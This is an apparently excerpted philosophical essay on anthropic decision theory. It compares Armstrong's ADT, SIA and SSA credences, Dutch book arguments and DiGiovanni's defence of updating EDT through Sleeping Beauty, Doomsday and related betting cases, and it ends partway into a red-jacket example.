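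Betting arguments have a similar gap. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in tails and judges each bet on its own. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each waking she accepts a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. After heads she has lost £15 and won £10, and after tails she has won £15 and lost £10 twice, so she is £5 down either way. But the total for tails adds the losses from two wakings. If she cares about how her wakings go on average, she counts a single £10 loss and is £5 up after tails, so the bets do not guarantee a loss by her own standard.

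Armstrong also doubts that a disagreement about these probabilities means much when it doesn't change what anyone does. He imagines copies who vote on a policy that passes only if they all support it. With two copies, each could consider herself responsible for half the result, or for all of it, because the policy would have failed without her vote. An agent who uses SIA and takes half the responsibility will vote the same way as one who uses SSA and takes all of it, so Armstrong concludes that their stated probabilities are only slogans.

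That conclusion is too strong for selfish copies, because their coupon prices depend on whether they use SIA or SSA. Armstrong therefore needs a separate argument to set their price without a self-locating credence.

### Three principles

Armstrong derives the coupon prices from three principles. Under the first, which he calls anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent who has the same preferences at two times will never give up anything of value at the earlier time to change her later decision. An outsider could exploit an agent who broke this rule by selling her something now and predictably buying it back for less later, or by doing the reverse.

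On Sunday, a Beauty with non-indexical preferences who gives all her winnings to one cause is in the position of the advance planner in the coupon bet. She needs only the coin's probability to decide that she wants her later selves to buy at any price up to 2/3, and by diachronic consistency they will. The same goes for a total copy-altruist. An average copy-altruist also needs only the coin's probability, but she sets the limit at 1/2, and her later selves keep to it.

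Beauty can have reason to care about the average across her wakings, though this may seem strange when both belong to one person. Armstrong describes a Beauty who takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once and values pleasures for the memory of them. After tails, the drug erases one of her two memories, so a week later she remembers one chocolate bar whether she ate one or two.

A reader of *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, an earlier instalment of Armstrong's argument, objected that the waking Beauty has information that Sunday's Beauty lacked, so the two could reasonably choose differently. Armstrong answers by applying the principle to conditional decisions, which state what the agent will do given each thing she might learn. On Sunday, Beauty can already decide what to pay if she finds herself awake and unsure of the day, so when she does, she has learned nothing that her plan did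 not cover. This answers the objection, but a halfer who thinks that the waking Beauty should maximise expected payoff according to her present beliefs will still reject the principle.

In the incubator, nobody exists before the toss to make a plan. Armstrong's second principle, irrelevant outside details, lets us add such a person. Under this principle, identical agents with the same preferences should decide the same way whether or not another copy with the same information is watching from outside. The onlooker then takes the place of Sunday's Beauty, and the prices of 2/3 and 1/2 follow as before. Armstrong recognises that some people will find this principle too strong, because the existence of extra observers is exactly what matters in many of these puzzles. He offers an equivalent version in which the copies decide as if one agent controlled them all, making the decision they would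 reach if they could confer without learning how many of them there were.

Neither of these principles covers selfish copies, because each copy wants the money for herself and so their preferences differ. For them, Armstrong uses a third principle, irrelevant inside details, which appears in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011) under an earlier name, "isomorphic decisions". Suppose that two cases have the same possible worlds, with the same probabilities and the same number of agents in each world. Suppose also that each decision the copies could make together has the same value to them in both cases. Under the principle, agents who know all this should decide alike in both.

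If all the copies buy, a selfish copy and an average copy-altruist value the result equally, whichever way the coin lands. Since the average copy-altruist pays up to 1/2, a selfish copy should too.

| Preference | Principle needed in Sleeping Beauty | Further principle needed in the incubator | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Diachronic consistency | Irrelevant outside details | 2/3 |
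| Copy-altruistic, total | Diachronic consistency | Irrelevant outside details | 2/3 |
| Copy-altruistic, average | Diachronic consistency | Irrelevant outside details | 1/2 |
| Indexically selfish | Diachronic consistency for the average copy-altruist, then irrelevant inside details | Irrelevant outside details | 1/2, on one of two meanings of "selfish" |

The same method works for attitudes between these types. Suppose a copy values £1 for the other copy as much as £*v* for herself. If both buy after tails, she values the result at (1 + *v*)(1 − *x*), so her break-even price is £(1 + *v*)/(2 + *v*). This is 50p at *v* = 0, 60p at *v* = ½, and £2/3 at *v* = 1, where she is a total copy-altruist.

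Armstrong calls her Sleeping Anti-Beauty when *v* = −1. The two copies in the tails world are rivals who will later fight to the death, so each counts the other's gain as an equal loss to herself. If the coin landed tails, buying the coupon gives her no net benefit at any price, and if it landed heads, buying it loses her money. She therefore won't pay anything for it. An observer who ignored her values would conclude that she was certain of heads, although she agrees with everyone else that the coin is fair.

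### The causal reasoner's objection

A causal reasoner has a good reason to reject the principle of irrelevant inside details, under which we compare two cases only by the outcomes in which all the copies act alike. She compares buying with not buying while holding the other copy's choice fixed, so she also considers outcomes in which only one copy buys. The selfish copy and the average copy-altruist value those outcomes differently. If one copy buys alone after tails, a selfish buyer gains 1 − *x*, but the average across the copies rises by only half that.

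In the previous section, a selfish copy pays more than an average copy-altruist under CDT and the same price under EDT, whichever rule sets their credences. The principle therefore agrees with evidential reasoning and conflicts with causal reasoning, so assuming it from the start favours evidential reasoning without an argument.

Armstrong tries to avoid the dispute by describing the agents as computer programs. Suppose a program can read its own source code and is instructed to assume that any identical program with the same input will give the same output. The assumption is true because identical deterministic programs do behave that way. One copy therefore cannot buy while the other refuses, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring that outcome. Armstrong adds that, from a certain point of view, the copies are literally the same agent.

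A causal reasoner can accept all of this about programs. She agrees that the other copy will do as she does, and denies only that this gives her a reason to act as if she were choosing for both. Armstrong says that identical causal decision theorists are not generally linked in his sense, but identical evidential decision theorists are. ADT is therefore better seen as a theory for agents who are willing to choose for all their copies than as a proof that agents should be willing to do so.

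In Three Awakenings, copies who treat their choices as one choice receive $200, while a causal reasoner receives $100. In the coupon bet, a causal reasoner who uses the self-indication assumption disagrees with anthropic decision theory only if she is selfish.

Manfred, a commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, attacked the principle in another way. Suppose a second toss separates the copies, so that each of the three possible people lives alone in her own world and a fourth, equally likely world is empty. A selfish person could still be any of three people, two of whom would win the bet. But an average copy-altruist now counts two winning worlds and one losing world, so her price rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Manfred concluded that the average copy-altruist's price cannot be a reliable guide to the selfish person's. Armstrong responded by requiring the two cases to have the same number of people in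 each world, which rules out the comparison. The objection also has less force against a halfer, because it assumes the thirder's view that the three people were equally likely before the second toss separated them.

### Whom the average covers

SSA's credences depend on the choice of reference class. ADT uses no reference class, but an average utilitarian must decide whose welfare to include in the average, and that choice affects her price in the same way.

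Suppose that eight other people exist whichever way the coin lands, and that Beauty cares about the average welfare of everyone. After heads, the population is nine and buying lowers the average by *x*/9. After tails, it is ten and the two copies' gains raise the average by 2(1 − *x*)/10. She breaks even when

*x*/9 = (1 − *x*)/5,

so her maximum price is 9/14, or about 64p. If she averaged over her copies alone, it would be 50p.

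SSA gives the same number if its reference class includes the eight outsiders. An observer drawn at random has a 1/9 chance of being a copy after heads and a 1/5 chance after tails, so someone who finds that she is a copy should have a credence of 9/14 in tails. With *k* outsiders, both the price and the credence are 2(1 + *k*)/(4 + 3*k*), which approaches 2/3 as *k* grows. In a large enough population, the extra copy hardly changes the number of people the average utilitarian divides by, so she behaves almost like a total utilitarian.

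The choice of group is easier to accept as a matter of values than as a matter of probability. Two people may reasonably differ over whether to care about strangers, and nobody expects evidence to settle it. It is harder to explain why a person's confidence in how a coin landed should depend on whether she classes eight strangers as observers of her own kind. A copy-altruist avoids the question because she leaves outsiders out of the average.

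For a selfish agent, averaging over the wrong group can give odd results even when nobody has a copy. Wei Dai, who devised the related updateless decision theory, gave Armstrong an example. Researchers take 100 people off the street and toss a coin. They tell 99 of them how it landed and the other person the opposite. You hear "heads", and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Most people would pay up to 99 cents. But if you average over only the people who might be you, meaning those who heard "heads", you would pay no more than 50 cents. At a price of *x* dollars, their average gain is 1 − *x* if the coin landed heads, and their average loss is *x* if it landed tails.

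Armstrong replied that an average over all 100 people gives the expected 99 cents, and that anyone who averages over a smaller group must account for how much more likely she was to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads. This works for ordinary people, because each is a particular person with a 99% chance of hearing the truth. For a copy, the likelihood that "I" would see something can depend on which copies count as me, which is close to the question ADT was meant to avoid.

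### Linked decisions

ADT needs a test of which decisions are linked, since agents can act alike without any connection between their decisions. Beauty and a stranger would each pick up a £20 note from the pavement. If Beauty left the note there, her copy would too, but the stranger would still take it. Armstrong calls two agents' decisions linked if both agents can prove that they will decide alike, even after taking into account that they know about the link.

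The last condition matters because, without it, the link between two programs' outputs could fail as soon as it affected a decision. Suppose the programs are identical except that only one is instructed to assume matching outputs. That program might correctly calculate that their outputs would match, but acting on that result would make it do something the other would not.

Under Armstrong's definition of ADT, an agent first finds all the decisions linked with her own, then maximises expected utility as if she controlled all of them at once, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. An SSA user must choose a reference class before she can calculate anything, but an ADT agent's class consists of the decisions she can prove are linked with hers.

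The definition can also cover agents who are not identical. In Armstrong's 2011 version, two agents want to raise money for the same cause, but one dislikes trading and suffers a personal cost of 5 pence if she buys a coupon. Both agents exist after tails, but only one exists after heads, and that agent is equally likely to be of either type.

At a price of 60p, an agent who treats her decision as unlinked to the other's calculates an expected return of ½(−0.60 + 0.40) = −10p, or −15p if she dislikes trading, so both refuse. If they assume that their decisions are linked, each counts two purchases after tails. The expected return is then ½(−0.60 + 2 × 0.40) = 10p, or 5p for the agent who dislikes trading, so both buy. They decide alike because each assumed a link, which makes the assumption self-confirming.

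At 66p, assuming that the two agents' decisions are linked leads to a contradiction. With a link, the return is 1p for the agent who doesn't mind trading and −4p for the one who does, so the first would buy and the second would refuse. They therefore cannot treat their decisions as linked, and both turn the coupon down. The assumption holds at prices below about 63p, where both would buy, and above 2/3 of a pound, where both would refuse even with a link.

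Armstrong proposes a rule that lets agents with somewhat different preferences act together without first proving that they are identical. An agent works out what she and the other agent would each decide if both assumed their decisions were linked. She accepts the link only if the two decisions match and the other agent follows the same rule.

His figures for unlinked agents depend on a step that does not fit easily with the rest of the theory. He keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 even for an agent who knows her own type, because any given Beauty had a 50% chance of being that type in either world. This treats her as a random member of whichever group exists, just as SSA does. But an agent of each type is certain to exist after tails and has only a half chance of existing after heads. Judged before the toss, a policy of buying at 60p by agents who don't mind trading would raise an average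 of ½ × 0.40 − ¼ × 0.60 = 5p for the cause, even if nobody else bought. The agent who dislikes trading would also gain, by just over 1p. On that calculation, neither would need a link to buy at 60p. Since the choice between the two calculations changes what unlinked agents do, ADT does not fully avoid the question of how to reason about which agent one is.

### Dividing the gains

Linking settles a decision only if the agents agree on which joint choice is best. Suppose two agents can cooperate on either of two plans, and both prefer either plan to no deal. One plan gives the first agent £7 and the second £3, and the other gives the reverse. Assuming that they will accept or refuse the first plan together would be self-confirming, but so would assuming the same about the second. ADT has no rule for choosing between the plans.

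Armstrong suggests that agents could agree to whatever division they would have wanted before knowing who they were. In simple cases, this would let them trade without threats or bargaining. But an agent who already knows that she is in the better position would have to give up her advantage, and Armstrong leaves open whether she should do so when nobody can exploit her for refusing. He also postpones the case in which agents are only probably linked, such as two broadly similar people in a prisoner's dilemma.

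The difficulty also arises in updateless decision theory more broadly. Armstrong describes ADT as a fragment of that theory applied to copies. *SUDT*, an essay that sets out a simplified version of the wider theory, acknowledges that its supporters only know how to solve very symmetrical games. Identical copies are the easiest case because, when they share a goal, they also agree on how to divide their winnings.

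### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher to make SIA look absurd. Physicists have two theories they consider equally likely, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the other does. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. By SIA, the larger universe is a trillion times as likely, because it contains a trillion times as many people in his situation. He is willing to bet on it at odds of up to a trillion to one, and would keep betting on it despite strong experimental evidence against it.

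Under ADT, the philosopher's bet depends on what he wants. Armstrong assumes that the larger universe also contains a trillion times as many philosophers who will make the same bet. If every universe contained exactly one such philosopher, even SIA would not favour the larger one. If he cares about the philosophers' total winnings, he will accept odds of up to a trillion to one, because a win in the larger universe is a win for a trillion times as many people. Even if an experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, he would accept odds of up to a million to one on the larger. He would probably lose, but he would take the bet because the total prize would be enormous.

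A selfish philosopher wins only one prize in either universe, so Armstrong has him bet at even odds, which removes the paradox. But even odds are right only if the philosopher regards an exact duplicate in the smaller universe as himself. They do not follow if he cares only about one particular body, which might not exist in the smaller universe.

Armstrong thinks that this difference in values explains why the story seems to count against SIA, while Sleeping Beauty often seems to support it. People tend to picture the philosopher as selfish towards his copies and Beauty as unselfish towards hers. If some of the philosophers were selfish and others altruistic, they would not count as linked, because they would want different things and could not prove that they would bet alike.

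The altruistic philosopher's behaviour is less odd on this account, but it is still extreme. Anyone who rejects huge bets on tiny probabilities in other settings will reject this one too. However, the oddity now belongs to a familiar part of decision theory and no longer depends on claims about how the philosopher can learn the size of the universe by reasoning alone.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is the corresponding problem for SSA. If humanity lasts a very long time, people alive today are among the first tiny fraction of all humans. If it ends soon, our place in the order of births is much less unusual. An SSA user whose reference class contains all humans therefore raises her probability that humanity will end soon.

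Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving some danger. If it survives, 100 people will ever have lived, and if not, only 10 will have. You know that you are among the first 10. A person drawn at random from everyone who ever lives is certain to be among the first 10 if humanity dies out, but has only a 1/10 chance if it survives. Under SSA, your credence in survival therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

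SIA cancels this shift. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* argues, following a point that Dieks first made, that if we treat possible observers like actual ones, you are more likely to exist at all in a long-lived species. In the small example, the longer history has 10 times as many people you could be, which exactly offsets the 1/10 chance of being an early one, so your credence in survival remains 1/2.

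Armstrong at first thought that ADT had no natural counterpart to the Doomsday argument, since selfish agents and average utilitarians would have no direct concern for humanity's survival. In a 2017 essay, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, he found one in the bets of an average utilitarian. Suppose that she can have a coupon that pays £1 to one person if humanity survives. The coupon pays only when 100 people share the average, so its expected value to her is

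½ × 1/100 = 0.005.

Another coupon pays £1 on an event that also has a 50% chance but has nothing to do with survival. If it pays, the money is equally likely to be averaged over 10 people or 100, so its expected value is

½ × (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/100) = 0.0275.

Both coupons have a 50% chance of paying, but she values the second 5½ times as much. A total utilitarian would value them equally. An observer who mistook her for a total utilitarian would infer that she gave survival a probability of 0.005/0.055 = 1/11, the same as under SSA. Her actual probability is still 1/2, but she discounts money that depends on survival because there would then be more people, and the same sum would raise the average less. Her bets on anything unrelated to survival look normal, just as the Doomsday argument affects only probabilities connected with survival.

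In other cases, too, average utilitarians act as if they accepted the strange conclusions of SSA. Bostrom imagined Adam and Eve, who want to sleep together but would be unhappy about a pregnancy that led to billions of descendants. Under SSA, they needn't worry about pregnancy, because they would be very unlikely to be the first two of so many people. If they are average utilitarians who follow ADT, they needn't worry either, even though they accept the usual chance of pregnancy. The pleasure is averaged over only two people if there is no pregnancy, while the distress of a pregnancy is averaged over billions and almost disappears. Similarly, a world government of average utilitarians could make a painful disaster less bad, but no less likely, by promising to create many happy people if it occurred.

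Total utilitarians have their own version, based on an argument by Katja Grace. One explanation for the lack of visible alien civilisations is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that nearly all life fails to pass. SIA raises the probability of a late filter, one still ahead of us, because more civilisations would then have reached our stage. Suppose an early and a late filter are equally likely. The early filter leaves one civilisation like ours, which faces no further danger, while the late filter leaves 100, each with a 50% chance of extinction. A total utilitarian who expects all the civilisations to choose as hers does compares an expected 50.5 units of benefit now (½ × 100 + ½ × 1) with 25.5 later (½ × 50 + ½ × 1). She will wait only if waiting makes each benefit at least 1.98 times as large. Someone who considered only her own civilisation's 75% chance of survival would wait for a benefit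 1.33 times as large.

These results explain why a person might act as if doom were near, but they don't refute someone who believes that it is. A reader of Armstrong's essay on the paradoxes pointed out that the original argument is about how to revise a belief after learning one's place in the order of births. It doesn't involve preferences for average or total welfare. An average utilitarian who follows ADT can place all her bets correctly without deciding whether that revision is sound.

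### What the theory leaves to belief

Another reader objected that a theory of anthropic reasoning shouldn't mention values, just as a theory of evidence doesn't. A third defended Armstrong with a case that involves no copies. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks A to guess the result. A correct guess of heads pays A $100, and a correct guess of tails pays B and C $100 each. A selfish A should guess heads, and an A who cares about everyone equally should guess tails. Their different guesses don't imply that they disagree about the coin. The case shows that it is normal for decisions to depend on values, so ADT's use of values is justified as long as its subject is decisions. But the case doesn't support the further claim that no questions about belief remain.

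*SUDT* describes a case in which agents do best by giving an answer they believe is very probably false. A machine makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin that has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. After heads, every copy is in a green room. After tails, one copy is in a green room and the rest are in red ones. The copies in green rooms must say "heads" or "tails", and disaster follows unless their answer matches the coin. All the copies want to avoid the disaster, so the best policy is to say "tails", which succeeds 99.9% of the time.

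A copy who sees green walls nonetheless has strong evidence of heads, because nearly all the green rooms are in the heads world. Both SIA and SSA, with all the copies as observers, give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. According to the essay, these may be good credences for someone curious about the world, but the copy should still answer "tails". The copies win or lose together, so the million green rooms after heads produce only one success. If ADT were also a theory of belief, a copy would have to base her credence on her answer and ignore the evidence from the green walls about the coin.

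The altruistic philosopher's case has the same gap. If he accepts the SIA probabilities, he expects to win his bet and will be surprised if the physicists find the smaller universe. If he uses only the ordinary probabilities, he thinks the two results equally likely and accepts unfavorable odds because winning would bring a larger total. He makes the same bet either way, and ADT gives no reason to prefer one set of expectations to the other.

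When he first defended the theory, Armstrong thought that no fact could make these expectations right or wrong. In the discussion of his Doomsday essay, he considers a person who may have an exact duplicate elsewhere in the universe and asks which of the two she is. He answers that she is both and controls the actions of both. If she still wants a probability, he asks what she needs it for.

In a 2019 essay, *Anthropic probabilities*, he instead accepts that such probabilities exist but holds that they answer different questions. In repeated runs of the incubator, 2/3 of the copies are in tails worlds, which matches the SIA probability of tails. Of the worlds containing a copy, 1/2 are tails worlds, which matches the SSA probability. A third question is what share of the worlds containing someone with exactly my experiences are tails worlds. If each copy watches its own series of random binary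 digits, that share starts at 1/2, rises to 3/5 after one digit and approaches 2/3 as more appear, because it is more likely that at least one of two people sees a particular long sequence than that a single person does.

On this later view, decision theory determines which question matters for a given choice. A total copy-altruist needs to know where most of the copies are, and an average copy-altruist needs to know which world is actual. This claim is more modest than the claim that values replace self-locating probabilities. It is also easier to defend, because it explains why the ADT prices match particular credences without treating those credences as meaningless. But a copy in the incubator who has no coupon to buy can still wonder whether someone is in the next room. She has nothing at stake that would make one question matter more than another, and ADT does not specify how confident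 she should be.

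## Keeping credences independent of values

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* holds that a copy in the incubator should judge the probability that someone is in the next room from her evidence alone. Her answer should stay the same if someone later sells her a coupon, she grows fond of the other copy, or she changes her mind about decision theory. These things may change what she buys, but they are not evidence of how the coin landed.

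On this view, it is a mistake to choose between SIA and SSA by which one leads an agent to follow the best advance plan. By that test, an evidential reasoner who cares about her copies' total winnings should use SSA, because using SIA would make her count her copies twice. DiGiovanni thinks she may still use SIA, or SSA with all observers in the reference class. He doesn't insist that SIA is correct, and he has some sympathy for the version of SSA that counts only the copies. But he thinks anyone who rejects SIA should do so because it is a bad way to weigh evidence, not because it combines badly with EDT.

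Critics of the combination say that it can lead to a guaranteed loss and that it counts the same evidence twice.

### A guaranteed loss

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, describes two bets that trap an evidential thirder. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 if the coin lands heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her another bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. He adds a few cents to each payoff so that she prefers to bet when she would otherwise be indifferent. The sums below leave out these extra cents.

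The Sunday bet is fair, so with the sweetener she accepts it. When she wakes, SIA gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads. If she reasons evidentially and cares about her total winnings, she expects to win $5 twice after tails, so the waking bet is worth

⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $10 = 0.

With the sweetener, she accepts this bet too, and so loses $5 overall however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she wins $15 and loses $20, and if it lands tails, she loses $15 and wins $5 twice.

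A selfish copy who also uses SIA counts only her own $5 after tails. To her, the waking bet is worth

⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $5 = −$10/3,

so she refuses it. A causal reasoner who uses SIA gets the same figure and also refuses, even if she cares about the total, because she holds the other copy's bet fixed. The trap therefore works only on someone who uses SIA, reasons evidentially and cares what her other waking wins.

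With suitable stakes, the bookmaker can exploit any concern she has for the other waking, even if she cares about it less than her own. Suppose she values each dollar that the other waking wins at 50 cents. She refuses Briggs's waking bet, but the bookmaker can raise the prize on tails to $7. The bet is then worth ⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $10.50, or about 33 cents, so she accepts. If the stake on Sunday was $17, she loses $3 whichever way the coin lands.

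A set of bets is a fair test of an agent's credences only if she knows which bets she will receive and when. Briggs uses this rule to reject an earlier argument by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which the thirder's second bet wins $10 on tails instead of $5. If the bookmaker offers that bet at every waking, she wins it twice after tails and ends up $5 ahead. If he offers it only on Monday, she can tell from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses the bet. He would have to mislead her about the schedule to make her lose on both heads and tails.

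However, Halpern's bets would be a guaranteed loss for someone who valued her average payoff across wakings, because she would count two $10 wins after tails as a single $10.

### The calculator bet

The researcher Paul Christiano makes the objection about double counting in *EDT with updating double counts*. In his example, an agent thinks that a mathematical statement X is as likely to be true as false. She then checks X with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it outputs "true". Christiano thinks she should clearly risk up to $99 to win $1 if X is true, because her credence in X should now be 99%. The example involves no coin and no difference in the number of copies.

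Suppose, however, that the universe is so large that it contains *N* copies of her, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99*N* of the copies see the answer "true", but if X is false, only 0.01*N* do. The copies who see "true" all decide alike. If they each risk *L* dollars, an evidential reasoner calculates an expected total of

0.99 × 0.99*N* × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × *L*.

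This is positive as long as *L* is below 9,801, so she will accept odds of up to 99² to 1. At a stake of $1,000, she expects an average gain of about 88 cents across all *N* copies. But before anyone uses a calculator, a policy of accepting that bet has an expected loss of about $4.50 per copy, and the highest stake worth accepting is $99.

She has used the calculator's answer twice, once to raise her credence in X and once to infer that more copies would be betting if X was true. Ordinary updating also gives 99%, since there are *N* copies whether X is true or false, so the problem is not specific to SIA. An evidential reasoner who cares about the total reaches the planner's limit of $99 only if she keeps her credence in X at 1/2 after seeing the answer. SSA gives this credence if only the copies who see "true" count as observers, because in a large enough universe somebody sees "true" in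 either case.

A selfish agent doesn't need to do anything so odd. She wins $1 or loses *L* however many others are betting, so she accepts when 0.99 × 1 exceeds 0.01 × *L*, which makes her limit $99. Christiano lists impartial values among his assumptions, and an agent with no concern for the copies' winnings doesn't count the copies a second time.

If the objection is that an agent's betting odds should match her credence, as it is sometimes put, it also counts against the combination that the critics recommend. An evidential reasoner who uses SSA and cares about the total has a credence of only 1/2 in tails but pays up to 2/3 for a coupon. Briggs accepts this mismatch and explains that an evidential reasoner's bet in one position is correlated with gains and losses in others. So the complaint about the calculator has to be that the agent's odds depart from the best advance plan.

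### Should a credence depend on what an agent cares about?

Both objections disappear when the agent is selfish, so an agent who chooses her credences to avoid them has to take her values into account. She also has to consider her decision theory, because causal reasoners who use SIA face neither problem. DiGiovanni finds this a bizarre way to form beliefs. The agent would have to adjust her credences about the world to compensate for how much she cares about other people's winnings, and he can't think of another subject in which that would make sense.

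The difficulty is greater for someone who is unsure which decision theory is right, as most people who have thought about it are. Suppose that Beauty gives EDT a probability of 60% and CDT 40%, and sets her credence in tails to the weighted average of the credences that suit each theory. Her credence is then 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ⅔, or about 57%. If a philosophy lecture raised her confidence in EDT to 90%, her credence in tails would fall to about 52%, even though the lecture gave her no evidence about the coin. Any other rule that makes her credence depend on her decision theory will have a similar result.

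DiGiovanni finds support in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised at how readily some writers adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, when they could simply bet that way. Carlsmith doubts that "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing" is an attractive rule. In the coupon bet, an evidential thirder who decides that 2/3 is the most she should pay can refuse to pay more without first persuading herself that the coin is as likely to have landed heads as tails.

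Other writers still use decision theory to defend a credence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) argues for the halfer's answer, so it has to address the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers, described in the previous section. The bets guarantee a halfer a loss only if she reasons causally. The paper argues that CDT is unsuitable for Sleeping Beauty, since Beauty knows that she will make the same choice on the other day. This lets a halfer avoid the loss, but it doesn't give a reason to be a halfer to anyone who rejects EDT, or to an evidential reasoner who thinks that beliefs need a justification other than the bets they lead to.

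### Committing in advance

If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she can easily avoid the loss in Briggs's trap. She has no new evidence yet, and she can see that accepting both bets would cost her $5. DiGiovanni points out that making a commitment is itself an act an agent can choose. Under EDT, she should therefore accept the Sunday bet and commit to refusing the other, and she would pay almost $5 for the chance to do this. An evidential thirder who can make commitments avoids the guaranteed loss without giving up SIA.

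If she can't commit, DiGiovanni thinks she should accept both bets. This sounds like throwing money away, but it doesn't look that way to her when she wakes. She now thinks tails twice as likely as heads, so she already expects to lose on the bet she made on Sunday:

⅓ × $15 − ⅔ × $15 = −$5.

Accepting the waking bet replaces an expected loss of $5 with a certain loss of a few cents less than $5. By her present credences, this makes her slightly better off.

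One objection is that someone who commits to act as if she had never updated doesn't really hold the updated belief. DiGiovanni replies that such an agent uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make. If a commitment has already settled what she will do on Monday, she has no decision to make then, even if her credences would have favoured another act. So he sees no inconsistency in using SIA when she is free to choose and following a plan once she has committed to it.

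DiGiovanni notes that the philosopher Brian Hedden had already defended a similar position, known as time-slice rationality. On that view, what a person should rationally do at a given time depends on her beliefs and desires at that time, and rationality doesn't also require her choices at different times to fit together. Suppose one person thinks the probability of heads is 1/2 and another thinks it is 1/3. A bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit by betting with both of them, but we wouldn't conclude that either was irrational. A defender of time-slice rationality treats Sunday's Beauty and Monday's Beauty in much the same way. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* had earlier argued that a halfer's vulnerability to losing money to a bookmaker doesn't show that she is irrational.

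The comparison is less convincing when both selves care about the same bank account. The bookmaker harms no interest that the two strangers share, but Sunday's Beauty and Monday's Beauty both want Beauty to have more money in total. If she took part in the experiment every week and never made a commitment, she would lose about $5 a week. DiGiovanni would have to answer that she should make the commitment, which works only for agents who get the chance to. In the incubator, nobody exists beforehand to commit, although nobody exists to accept the Sunday bet either.

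Commitment may also change more than one choice. In an exchange with DiGiovanni, Wei Dai argues that an agent who could rewrite herself would want to give up both updating and selfish values.

### When the advance plan is the standard

Some philosophers and decision theorists regard it as a basic requirement that every act fit the best advance plan, whether or not the agent has committed to it. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute them, but says he sees no reason for Beauty to decide as if it were still Sunday. A person who starts from this requirement already objects to any choice that departs from the plan, so she doesn't need Briggs's bets to persuade her.

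His argument against the requirement is that, once the coin has landed, the world in which it landed the other way doesn't exist. An agent should act on how likely the actual world is to be of each kind and on what her choice reveals about other people's choices. This argument is stronger when the agent has seen how the coin landed. When Beauty wakes, she hasn't seen it, so she still has to weigh both heads and tails, as she did on Sunday. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether the weights should have changed since then, because they disagree about what she learns by waking. Their dispute is about evidence, and DiGiovanni thinks the argument should be about evidence too.

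Christiano argues more directly for leaving updated credences out of the calculation. He thinks there is a good, simple argument for EDT, but none for using it with beliefs already conditioned on the agent's observations. He says the usual arguments for updating either count the observers across possible worlds who would see the same thing or appeal to Dutch books. Both kinds of argument are about how to bet. An evidential reasoner who starts from her original probabilities already bets correctly, so her "belief" after an observation is just a name for the odds she accepts.

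In reply, DiGiovanni asks whether someone who only ever faced one decision, with no bookmaker and no long run, would have no reason to believe one thing more than another. He also finds Christiano's position uneven because it allows considerations such as simplicity to guide an agent's original probabilities, but doesn't allow similar considerations to guide how she changes them.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but adding red both times gives the wrong colour. Likewise, SIA accounts for the second waking by raising the probability of tails, while EDT does so by raising the payoff, and an agent should do only one of these. DiGiovanni rejected the comparison because the recipes have the same purpose, while SIA is a rule about what to believe and EDT is a rule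 about what to do. The analogy does describe how the double counting happens, but it doesn't show that SIA or EDT is wrong unless we already accept that the aim is to match the best advance plan.

### Reasons and verdicts

DiGiovanni developed this disagreement into a general argument about method in *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026). He imagines a friend who plays a complicated dice game at a casino because it seems obvious to him that he should. The friend can't work out the odds, but he concludes that the winning outcomes must be likely, since otherwise it wouldn't make sense to play. He has used his judgment that he should play to justify the beliefs that were supposed to support it.

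According to DiGiovanni, a judgement that someone should choose an act is a claim that there are good enough reasons to choose it, so the judgement itself can't be one of those reasons. A strong intuition about a case may help us discover a reason, but we then have to ask whether we find that reason convincing by itself. In his view, beliefs and values justify preferences, which in turn justify choices. He thinks this would undermine most Dutch book arguments, because they work back from a pattern of choices to the beliefs.

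DiGiovanni accepts that an intuition may reflect a good reason that we can't yet put into words, but he doubts that such intuitions are reliable once we have thought about a problem for a long time. We get quick feedback on reasons that are easy to state, but very little on reasons that take years to find. He says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's intuitions often predicted the reasons they later discovered.

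The argument works well against someone who says only that betting at 9,801 to 1 is clearly wrong and that the agent's credence must therefore be at fault. It is less effective against someone who thinks it irrational to make a plan and then depart from it without learning anything unexpected. DiGiovanni himself lists "It seems irrational to be dynamically inconsistent" among the things that can count as a reason. Someone who rejects the waking bet for that reason is arguing backwards only if she goes on to conclude that tails has a probability of 1/2.

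### Ten people and their red jackets

Even if we judge credences by the best advance plan, refusing to update is not always the best policy for an evidential reasoner. DiGiovanni shows this by turning one of Carlsmith's examples into a bet. Ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, God gives only that person a red jacket, and on tails, all ten get one. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $(1 + *C*) on heads and costs $1 on tails. You see that your jacket is red, but you can't see the other people.

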